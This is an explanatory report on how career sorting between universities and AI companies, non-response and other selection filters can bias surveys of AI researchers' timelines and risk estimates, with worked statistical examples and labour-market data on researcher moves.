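# Career selection and bias in surveys of AI experts

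## What AI expert surveys measure and where selection enters

In a survey of AI experts, people who study or build AI estimate when it will reach a stated level of ability and how good or bad the consequences will be. There is no established method for forecasting either, so these experts' guesses are among the few kinds of evidence that governments, journalists and other researchers can cite.

Perhaps the best-known figure of this kind comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among researchers published at leading AI conferences and journals. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) comb ​ines their answers into an estimated 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

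80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists the 2047 estimate under "AI researchers in general". The respondents were a narrower group. They had published in 2022 at one of six venues, the survey team had found a working email address for them, and they were among the 15% who replied. University and company researchers could both qualify, but a researcher who left a university for a company in 2020 and published nothing afterwards could not. If such researchers expect faster progress than their former colleagues, 2047 is too late as an estimate of the whole field's opinion, but if they expect the same, leaving them out doesn't bias the estimate.

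### Terms

A *timeline* is one person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, usually the year by which that person gives it a 50% chance. The level in the ESPAI figure is *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the same label in a survey of 2012 and 2013 for a machine that can do most human jobs as well as an ordinary person. That standard is much less demanding, so the years from the two surveys are estimates for different levels of AI.

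The 2047 date combines the HLMI answers of 1,714 people, each of whom gave three pairs of a year and a probability (say, 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The result also depends on phrasing: the combined answer put HLMI 17 years away for the half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away for the half who were given years and asked for probabilities. Every curve has the same weight in the average, so the make-up of the sample directly affects the published year. But a selection effect of a few years would be much smaller than the 17-year gap between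 the two phrasings.

A *risk estimate* is the probability a person gives to human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe from AI. ESPAI also words this question in several ways. One version covers AI advances in general, another covers only catastrophes that follow from human inability to control AI, and another covers only the next 100 years. A person can hold an early timeline and a low risk estimate, or the reverse, so selection could distort one kind of answer without distorting the other.

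A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Definitions vary slightly between authors. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, count those three plus Meta and xAI. A *superforecaster* is someone researchers selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political events. Most superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI.

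### Five steps between a belief and a published figure

A person must get through five steps before their opinion appears in a survey's results, and at each step people with some beliefs may drop out more often than people with others.

1. Entering AI research. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the case that people who expect quick progress are likelier to take up the subject than people who expect little of it.
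2. Choosing a university or a company. Some of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs.
3. Continuing to publish. A scientist whose work stays inside a company disappears from the author lists where a survey team looks for names.
4. Being invited. Müller and Bostrom drew their largest group, 72 of 170 respondents, from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a specialism whose members work on building general intelligence and might well expect it early, as Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, observes.
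5. Answering. The AGI group was also the keenest to complete that questionnaire, according to Walsh, and its members typically gave earlier dates for HLMI than the other respondents did.

A survey's *sampling frame* is the list of people from which it draws its invitations. *Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer differ in their views from those who do not. This report uses *career sorting* to describe how people with different beliefs choose different employers, so that average beliefs differ between workplaces.

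A filter distorts an average only when the chance of passing it depends on belief, or on something correlated with belief. For example, heavily cited authors answered ESPAI less often than others in 2023, but citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts, so the lower response rate probably had little effect on the headline forecast year.

These filters can also bias surveys in opposite directions. Selection into AI research fills the field with people who expect more of AI than equally well-informed outsiders would, which led AI Impacts to conclude that expert timelines are probably too early, perhaps by decades. Career sorting may then move some of the people with the highest expectations out of universities. A survey of academics could therefore give timelines that are earlier than a well-informed outsider's but later than those of the field as a whole.

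A remedy for one filter also does not correct the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists several precautions: individual letters to every author the team could contact, payment, repeated reminders, and an invitation that does not mention risk. These are sensible measures for reducing bias at the invitation and response stages, but none of them reaches people who have stopped publishing.

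### Three things a survey might be for

Statistical bias is the difference between a survey's average result over many repetitions and the quantity its users want to know. So the claim that a survey is biased has no definite meaning until someone names that quantity. For AI surveys, it could be the average view of academic AI researchers, the average view of all AI researchers, or the best-informed forecast, meaning the date or probability someone would give after weighing all the available evidence well.

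A survey that accurately measures one group's opinion can still misstate the opinion of the whole field. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, with 600 in universities whose timelines average 2050 and 400 in companies whose timelines average 2035. A survey that reaches every academic and nobody else will report 2050, which is exactly right for academics but six years later than the field's average of 2044.

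Making a survey more representative of the field can make its forecast less accurate. The forecast's accuracy depends on which date the evidence supports, and counting researchers can't establish that. The academic survey gives 2050, and adding the company researchers would move it to 2044. If the evidence supports 2040, adding them would cut the error from ten years to four. If the evidence supports 2055, adding them would increase the error from five years to eleven, even though the survey would then measure the field's opinion perfectly.

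A larger sample does not correct for selection. ESPAI had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, and the confidence band around its forecast narrowed. Grace and colleagues attributed this to the larger sample, not to converging views. The band measures only how precisely the survey estimates the views of the population it sampled, not how people outside that population would answer.

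Some surveys of AI experts are intended to measure what researchers currently think. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in universities, companies and government "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers as evidence of how people close to the technology currently perceive its risks, and disclaimed any predictive power. AI Impacts defends ESPAI partly on similar grounds, arguing that people used to claim nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that a survey can refute this even if its figures are rough guesses. Selection hardly matters for this purpose, since almost any sample with a fair number of worried researchers would do.

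Grace and colleagues write that their results are robust evidence of what "the majority of AI researchers" thought about catastrophic risk, but they sampled recent authors at six venues. Applying the results to AI researchers in general requires assuming that those who no longer publish hold broadly similar views.

Other projects aim more directly at accurate forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and deliberating about catastrophic risks (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one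 of its rounds. An expert panel meant to forecast accurately need not represent the field, but it raises a different selection problem, because its accuracy depends on how well its experts were chosen.

### When a difference between groups is a bias

The *belief gap* is the difference between the average belief of company researchers and that of academic researchers. When a survey is meant to measure the opinion of the whole field, a belief gap is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that surveys of academics are skewed, because leaving out a group with different beliefs misstates the average, whatever made the beliefs different. When the goal is the best forecast, it also matters why the groups differ, because one may know more than the other.

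Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the frontier-lab staff about explosive growth in AI abilities. Some at the labs pointed to first-hand experience of how fast the models had improved. This would be an *exposure effect*, a change in belief that comes from working somewhere, as opposed to a belief held before joining. Others described a university culture in which anyone who raises such scenarios risks looking like a crank. Sceptics noted that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate. Finally, some researchers had moved to the labs because they already believed in explosive growth, which is the only one of these explanations that involves career sorting. The sample was small and not random, so the interviews cannot show how much each cause contributes to the gap.

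Academics and company researchers may also differ in what they are willing to say. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher attributes the caution of university colleagues to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. Such caution could lead an academic to state a later timeline than a company researcher even when the two privately agree.

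Insiders sometimes do know more. By early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress from outside the labs, promptly moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that an AI system good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the estimate, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Anthropic's staff had presumably seen some of this speedup before anyone published an estimate of it, so part of any gap between their beliefs and outsiders' at that time would have reflected evidence rather than temperament.

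Forecasters' track records don't cleanly separate knowledge from selection. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. We would see this pattern if the people closest to the technology knew more, but also if companies attracted people who always expect fast progress and progress then happened to be fast.

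AI Impacts ran into the same difficulty with older predictions, in which the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median among other AI researchers. It granted that expertise was hard to rule out as the cause, and proposed the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. That limit holds only if nothing else made the AGI researchers' predictions later. AI Impacts allows that expertise could shift predictions in either direction, and if it made these predictions later, the selection bias could be larger than the gap.

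The puzzle appears even within a single survey, ESPAI, where respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may improve the estimate, or worried people may think about it more, as Grace and colleagues say of a similar contrast in their data. Answers collected at one time are consistent with both explanations. Separating the corresponding explanations for career choice requires some record of what people believed before they changed employer.

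## How career choices based on belief would shift an academic average

Even without a record of what people used to believe, simple arithmetic shows how far career choice could shift an academic average. Suppose every AI researcher works either in a university or in a company, and call the share in companies *w*. Then

field mean = (1 − w) × academic mean + w × company mean

and subtracting the academic mean from both sides gives

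field mean − academic mean = w × (company mean − academic mean).

The bracketed term on the right is the belief gap, so a perfect survey of academics misses the field's average by *w* times that gap. If the gap is 20 years, the academic average is off by two years when companies employ 10% of researchers and by ten years when they employ half.

Survey statisticians use the same relation for people who don't reply. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) explains that the bias depends both on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from those who answered. It cites a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias. Similarly, a large move of researchers into companies doesn't by itself show that academic surveys are skewed.

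### A field of 10,000 researchers

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 researchers who all start in universities, 30% have short timelines. Companies then hire 60% of those researchers and 30% of the others.

| | Short timelines | Longer timelines | Total | Share with short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 1,200 | 4,900 | 6,100 | 19.7% |
| Companies | 1,800 | 2,100 | 3,900 | 46.2% |
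| Whole field | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 30.0% |

A survey of the remaining academics would find that about 20% of them have short timelines, ten points below the true 30%. The identity gives the same answer, since multiplying *w* (0.39) by the gap (26.5 points) gives 10.3 points.

If everyone with a short timeline expects HLMI in 2035 and everyone else expects it in 2055, the field's mean is 2049 and the academic mean is about 2051. The academic mean shifts by only about two years, even though people with short timelines are twice as likely to leave and disagree with their colleagues by 20 years.

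The identity applies to whatever people believe on the day of the survey, so it can't separate career sorting from an exposure effect. Suppose a quarter of the 2,100 company researchers with longer timelines switch to short timelines after they arrive. Then 60% of company researchers and 35% of the field hold short timelines, and the academic shortfall grows from 10.3 points to 15.6. The survey of academics understates the share of the field with short timelines by 15.6 points, but career sorting accounts for only 10.3 of them.

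### Means, medians and the published year

The identity holds for means and for shares, since a share is a mean of ones and zeros, but it fails for medians. In the example above, the median academic, the median company researcher and the median member of the whole field all answer 2055. Short timelines are a minority view in both academia and companies, so comparing medians would not reveal the sorting.

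Medians can also exaggerate the shift. If 55% of the field starts with short timelines and the same proportions leave, the field's median is 2035, but only 41% of the remaining academics have short timelines, so their median is 2055. That is 20 years later, although the mean is less than three years later. Real answers are spread more evenly, which makes the difference in medians smaller, but multiplying that difference by *w* is still not valid.

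Grace and colleagues take the ESPAI headline year from an averaged probability curve, as the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The identity is exact for the curve's height in any given year, but not for the headline year. Dividing the gap in height by the slope of the academics' curve gives the gap in years. If the academics' curve is at 42% when the whole field's curve reaches 50%, and rises two points a year from there, the academics' headline year will be four years later than the field's.

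### The covariance form

Most beliefs are matters of degree, and the chance of leaving may rise gradually as a person's timeline shortens. A more general formula covers this. Let *B* be a researcher's belief, expressed as a number, and let *S* be 1 if the researcher stays in a university and 0 if not. The academic mean is the average of *S* × *B* over the whole field, divided by the average of *S*. Subtracting the field's mean of *B* gives

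academic mean − field mean = Cov(B, S) ÷ P(S = 1).

The shift in the academic average equals the covariance of belief and staying in academia, divided by the probability of staying. In the 10,000-researcher example, 12% of researchers have short timelines and stay. If belief and staying were unrelated, the figure would be 30% × 61%, or 18.3%. The covariance is therefore −6.3 points, and dividing by 0.61 gives the 10.3-point shortfall.

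Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, derives this equation for any sample, whether it arose by lottery, self-selection or accident. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumption about probability, but it does need truthful answers. If academics state later dates than they privately believe, that adds a further error.

Because the formula works for any filter, *S* can also stand for "appears in the survey's results", which covers publishing, invitation and response as well as career choice. Meng splits the error into three factors: the correlation between belief and inclusion, a term that grows as the included share of the population shrinks, and the spread of beliefs. A tiny correlation can therefore cause a large error when a survey includes only a small part of the population. In data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated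 a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with AI researchers. In the example, the correlation between having a short timeline and staying at a university is −0.28. If a random 15% of the academics then answer a survey, the correlation between having a short timeline and appearing in the results is only −0.07, but the expected shortfall is still 10.3 points.

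### When pay and tastes also decide who moves

Few people choose an employer based on a forecast alone. Labour economists study such choices with the Roy model, named after a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy about a village where people either hunt rabbits or fish. Its core idea, as *Self-selection* (Williams, 2015) describes it, is that people don't choose occupations at random. Each person compares what they could earn in the two occupations and takes the better option, so the difference between hunters' and fishers' earnings reflects both the occupations and the people who chose them. A gap in beliefs between academic and industry researchers likewise reflects both the workplaces and the people who chose them.

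Later versions add a cost of moving and reasons other than pay. Henry, Méango and Mourifié (2020), in *Revealing gender-specific costs of STEM in an extended Roy model*, treat such a reason as a compensating wage differential, meaning the amount of pay that would make up for it. In an AI researcher's case, one can say that the person leaves a university when

pay gain + taste for company work + pull of belief > cost of moving.

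In this model, the shorter a researcher's timeline, the more their belief influences their career choice. They might be excited to work where they expect HLMI to be built soon, or want to share in the profits. The more pay gains and tastes vary among researchers, the less a researcher's timeline determines where they work.

The formula in Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, shows by how much. If all the terms follow normal distributions, the average shift among people on either side of a choice is proportional to the correlation between the trait in question and the overall inclination to choose that side. For those who stay in universities,

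delay in the academic mean = ρ × σ × φ(z) ÷ (1 − w),

where ρ is the correlation between expecting AI early and being inclined to leave, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of timelines across the field, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off between stayers and leavers. The table applies this with *w* at 0.39, timelines that have a standard deviation of ten years, and beliefs that are unrelated to pay and tastes.

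| Spread of pay and tastes, relative to spread in the pull of belief | Correlation ρ | Academic mean later than the field's by | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: belief alone decides | 1.00 | 6.3 years | 16 years |
| Equal | 0.71 | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| Three times as large | 0.32 | 2.0 years | 5 years |
| Ten times as large | 0.10 | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

Research on scientists in general suggests that pay and tastes strongly affect career choice. Boudou (2024), in *Competing for Scientific Talent*, studied 21,406 people who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2013. In these preliminary results, starting in industry raised earnings by an estimated 85% for those who did so, but would have raised them by only 2% for those who started in academia, as Roy's model predicts. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) found that scientists who care more about nonmonetary rewards tend to go into academia.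 Neither study measured beliefs about the future of a technology, so they support a large spread in the other terms but don't show how strongly belief affects career choice.

High company pay weakens sorting by belief only when some researchers stand to gain much more from it than others. A raise worth the same to everyone draws more people out of academia, and those who stay are more strongly selected by belief. In the third row of the table, if such a raise increased the share of researchers in companies from 39% to 60%, the academic mean would be three years later than the field's instead of two.

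Pay could also strengthen belief sorting if it correlates with belief. Companies may offer the most to people who know how to train large models, and those people may have chosen that work because they expected a lot from it. Companies would then tend to hire researchers with short timelines, even if nobody considered timelines when accepting a job. This would shift the average in a survey of academics just as if researchers had chosen jobs based on their timelines.

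### Why the direction is uncertain for risk estimates

Beliefs about timelines, at least, should push career choices in a fairly clear direction, because someone who expects HLMI soon has more reason to want to work at a company building it. But economists have learned to be careful about assuming the direction of selection. Early work on migration assumed that the most able people gain most by moving. Williams explains that in the Roy model the direction depends on how well each country rewards ability, and describes a study of Norway during the mass migration to America, in which urban men with poorer prospects at home were more likely to leave.

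The same belief about AI risk can lead people to opposite career choices. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* tells readers who want to reduce catastrophic risk that a job at such a company is an important option to consider, though its impact is hard to assess. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives nearly the opposite advice, arguing that helping frontier research along is probably "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make" and that safety jobs are little better because most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling. 80,000 Hours put a similar question to 11 experts for *Anonymous advice* and published their answers to show the range of views.

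Some worried researchers also leave their jobs. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Key staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). So people with similar fears made different career decisions in the same week.

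These flows can cancel out. Suppose again that a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,000 are worried and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while the other 8,000 put it at 5%. The field's mean is 8%. Suppose also that 40% of the unworried work in companies. If worry had no effect on careers, 40% of the worried, or 800 people, would work there too. Now suppose that 400 worried people who would have stayed in universities join companies to work on safety, 200 who would have joined companies refuse, and another 200 join but later resign and return to a university. The number of worried researchers in companies is still 800 (800 + 400 − 200 − 200). In both companies and universities, one researcher in five is worried and the mean is 8%, so a survey of academics has no skew, even though 800 people work somewhere different because they are worried.

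The balance depends on how many people make each choice. If 800 people join companies for safety reasons instead of 400, the academic mean falls to 7.1% and the company mean rises to 9.1%. If 600 refuse to join instead of 200, the academic mean rises to 8.8% and the company mean falls to 6.7%.

The averages can also differ when the same proportion of people is worried in companies and universities. People who join a lab to make it safer presumably think the problem is solvable, while those who refuse to join may think it is not. Suppose the 800 worried people in companies average 15% and the 1,200 in universities average 23%, which keeps the average of all the worried at 20%. The company mean is then 7% and the academic mean 8.7%. A worried researcher who resigns may also leave research altogether and be counted in neither average.

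### Optimists entering the field

The concern about career sorting resembles an earlier argument from AI Impacts that optimists are more likely to enter AI research at all. On this argument, a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other influences, such as general optimism or a view of how technology has developed in the past. Even if these other influences caused no error on average across the whole population, people whose timelines were too early would enter the field more often.

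The evidence came from public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 among researchers who work on AGI and 2051 among other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher, compared with an expected 50% if the two groups thought alike. The samples were small, with 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, and Grace calls the sorting into groups quick and imprecise.

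AI Impacts treated this gap as an upper limit on the selection bias, partly because wishful thinking and overconfidence about their own projects would also lead AGI researchers to predict earlier dates. Grace asked whether the distribution of predictions could distinguish selection from overconfidence and expertise. Selection should make AGI researchers' predictions resemble the early part of the AI researchers' distribution, overconfidence should shorten all the predicted waiting times, and expertise might narrow the range of dates. All three explanations fit the data about equally well.

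AI Impacts also proposed a ceiling of several more decades for the effect of selection into AI research as a whole, the step that matters most for surveys like ESPAI. This ceiling is much less certain. It is based on a comparison with six "other" people whose median was 2101, and AI Impacts mentions a different survey in which computer scientists and other academics did not differ much. Grace also notes that people who make public predictions have shorter timelines than people in more random surveys. If the six had shorter timelines than typical outsiders, the gap between AI researchers and typical outsiders is larger than the data show, and the proposed ceiling is too low.

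AI Impacts reasoned that when a small group of optimists splits off from a large field, most of the bias ends up in the small group. This follows from the *w*-times-gap identity. If AGI researchers are 5% of the field and the gap is 18 years, the average for the other 95% differs from the field's mean by less than one year, and the average for AGI researchers differs by about 17. The argument applies very differently to today's labs, because the error in the remaining group's average grows in proportion to the share who leave. If companies employ 39% of researchers, the average for the remaining academics differs from the field's mean by 39% of the gap.

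The Roy-model formula can also be used to compare selection into the field with the opposing effect of sorting within it. Suppose one in a hundred equally well-informed people goes into AI research, and belief influences this choice as strongly as in the third row of the earlier table. With the same ten-year spread of timelines, the field's mean would be about 8.4 years earlier than the well-informed population's. Sorting into labs would then make the academic mean about two years later than the field's, but still more than six years earlier than the well-informed population's. Entry causes the larger shift because it is much more selective, drawing 1% of people from one end of the distribution, whereas 61% of researchers stay in universities.

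## Who leaves universities for AI companies

The gap between the academic average and the whole field's average depends partly on *w*, the share of researchers who work in companies. The worked examples set *w* at 39%, but the real value is hard to find. Most studies of researchers' careers infer employers from the affiliations on papers, so they lose track of anyone who stops publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by linking publications to US payroll records for 42,000 AI researchers. It found that 68% of AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

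"Industry" here means any main employer other than a university, college or business school. It covers hospitals as well as Google, so 68% is too high a value for *w* if the question is about AI companies.

### Linking papers to payrolls

The publications come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers with their authors' names and affiliations. The payroll records, from state unemployment insurance systems, cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs in the United States and list each worker's employer and quarterly earnings.

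The two sources share no identifier, so Akcigit and colleagues matched them in three steps. They searched Census records for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, which often produced several candidates. They then found that institution in the Census Bureau's register of businesses. Finally, they looked for a candidate who had worked for that employer within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63% of paper-author pairs. The method tends to miss people who live far from the institution they list, and it is prone to errors with the 16% of authors whose first or last name appears only as an initial. But once a person is matched, the payroll records show their later jobs whether or not they publish again.

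In this study, an AI researcher is anyone whose most frequent field of publication is artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimization or data science. A single paper is enough, and people apparently keep the status permanently. A software engineer who wrote one conference paper as a student therefore counts as an AI researcher in industry. This probably helps explain why industry had 68% of the researchers but only 32% of the papers at the end of the period. Taken at face value, those shares imply that academics published about four and a half times as many papers per person.

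### Most company researchers did not leave a university job

The number of AI researchers working mainly in academia grew from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

Of the 42,000 people in the records over the whole period, about 28,000 worked in industry at some point and 20,500 in academia, so roughly 6,500 must have worked in both. More than three quarters of the industry researchers therefore never had a main job at an American university in these records. Some of them had been doctoral students on stipends that payroll records miss, and others had studied abroad. Even so, most career sorting seems to happen when people choose their first job, and much less when established academics resign. Few professors leave for industry. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 221 professors at North American universities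 accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year.

The share of all academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. About 70% of those who moved stayed in industry over the next five years. At 3.4% a year, 29% of a group of academics would leave within a decade, before subtracting any who return.

Among academics under 40, the yearly rate of moves to companies rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Some of these moves are graduations, because doctoral students who earn wages as teaching or research assistants count as academics here. After 2017 the growth came from moves to "incumbents", which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of moves to incumbents rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed at 2.6%. Google,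 founded in 1998, reached the age threshold in 2018, so part of the rise may come from its reclassification as an incumbent. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was too young to be an incumbent.

Researchers over 45 were much less likely to join information companies and tended to go into health care instead, so many of their moves to "industry" did not involve building frontier models.

The industry and academic workforces have also become less similar in age and sex. The median age of AI researchers fell from 39 to 37 in industry but stayed at about 42 in academia. Women's share rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

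Researchers born in the United States made up 51% of industry's AI researchers in 2001–2010 and 45% in 2011–2021, although their number rose by about 4,300 as the workforce grew. The share born in China rose from 15% to 19%, and the share born in India from 8% to 10%. These shares describe the makeup of the industry workforce, not the rate at which academics leave for it, so they don't show that Chinese-born academics are more likely to move than American-born ones.

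### The pay gap is widest at the top

In 2001, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of industry earnings made about $595,000 a year, compared with $301,000 at the same percentile in academia. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The gap had grown fivefold to about $1.5 million, and the industry figure excludes unexercised stock options. Offers have since gone much higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, first published in *Nature*.

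For most people the pay difference is far smaller. Men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia in 2011–2021, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Including doctoral students and adjunct teachers lowers the academic averages.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that, three years after leaving for industry, researchers' pay had risen 63% relative to that of similar people who had moved between universities. Before moving, they had earned on average about 37% less than this comparison group, so the gain would bring them roughly level.

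The gain from moving evidently varies a great deal between researchers, which in the Roy model tends to weaken sorting by belief.

### Publishing falls after a move

The best estimate of how moving to industry affects publishing comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who compared researchers who left academia for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who changed universities. Because both groups moved, the comparison partly controls for differences between people who change jobs and people who stay. The sample includes only people who spent four years in academia before the move and four in industry from the move onwards, so it leaves out new graduates and people who worked only briefly at a company.

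By the third year after the move, the researchers in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group. They had averaged 2.1 papers a year before the move, so a 65% drop would leave them with about 0.7. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%. Their patents rose by 530%, from only 0.06 a year to about 0.4.

The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the moves, so the move, or something that happened at the same time, probably caused the fall. The comparison could not rule out that some researchers had already lost interest in publishing when they chose to leave.

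In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar fall with different data. They matched authors at 89 computer science conferences to profiles on a professional networking site to get career histories for about 150,000 people worldwide. Five years after researchers joined one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM), their publication output had fallen by 57% relative to that of people who had taken tenure-track posts. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their other computer science papers by 65%. These researchers' output had been rising steeply before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues acknowledge that if they were working harder to get hired, the estimate overstates the decline.

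Publishing also makes researchers more likely to move to a company. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, releases its rejected submissions along with the referees' scores. Miserocchi and colleagues used these to compare researchers whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected but who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Companies thus tend to hire people soon after a success that makes them visible. Those people then publish less, which can drop them from the author lists that surveys use for invitations.

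Both estimates of the fall in publishing are based on moves made by about 2018, so they may not hold for people who have joined OpenAI or Anthropic since.

### The "100 times more likely" figure

According to Schneier and Sanders's essay, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than those ten years in with average citations. The essay attributes this figure to a model based on nearly seven million papers.

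*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, to study moves from universities to industry. It found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their later research tended to be less novel and less influential. A literature inventory, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), gives the size of the dataset as 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers.

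Two of the same researchers had studied the question before. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used a Cox survival model, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event depends on time and on personal traits. For a researcher who has not yet moved, it takes the form

chance of moving this year = baseline for that year × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

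where each *x* is a trait, such as citations, and each *b* is the strength of its effect. If the 2025 model works in the same way and measures time in career years, the ratio between a highly cited researcher in year five and an average one in year ten is

(baseline in year 5 ÷ baseline in year 10) × exp(*b* × difference in citations).

The effects of career stage and citations multiply. For example, a fivefold effect of career stage and a twentyfold effect of citations would give a ratio of 100. That ratio compares researchers who are both young and highly cited with ordinary researchers, so the ratio for all young researchers, or for all highly cited ones, could be far lower. In the Census-linked data, academics under 40 left at about twice the rate of academics of all ages.

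A ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. If an average ten-year veteran has a 0.1% chance of moving in a given year, the young star has a 10% chance and will probably stay. If the veteran's chance is 0.01%, the star's is 1%.

Some of the hundredfold difference could also reflect who keeps publishing rather than who leaves. A study that identifies employers from papers can detect a move only if the researcher publishes under the new affiliation. A star hired to do publishable research remains visible, but an average veteran who takes a product job and stops publishing may never appear to have moved.

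The departure of the most cited researchers matters less for an opinion survey than the ratio suggests. If the most cited 1% of researchers all worked in companies, they would contribute only one percentage point to *w*. ESPAI's HLMI forecasts also did not vary significantly with citations.

### Where new PhDs go

Of the data on who leaves universities for AI companies, only the data on first jobs include figures from after the release of ChatGPT. In 2011, new AI PhDs split almost evenly between industry (40.9%) and academia (41.6%), but by 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia, according to *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, had already recorded a fall in academia's share from 42.1% in 2010 to 23.7% in 2019.

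That trend has since turned. In 2024, Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, put industry's share in the United States and Canada at 62.75% and academia's at 31.59%. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the number of new AI PhDs grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, industry's share stayed flat, and all the growth went to academia.

Those last two statements can't both be exactly right, since industry's share must fall if academia takes all the growth. The 2022 and 2024 percentages together give a rough idea of what happened. For every 100 graduates in 2022, there were 122 in 2024. The number entering industry rose from about 71 to 77, and the number entering academia from 20 to 39. The number entering industry therefore stayed closer to flat than industry's share did, although the percentages come from different reports and may not be fully comparable.

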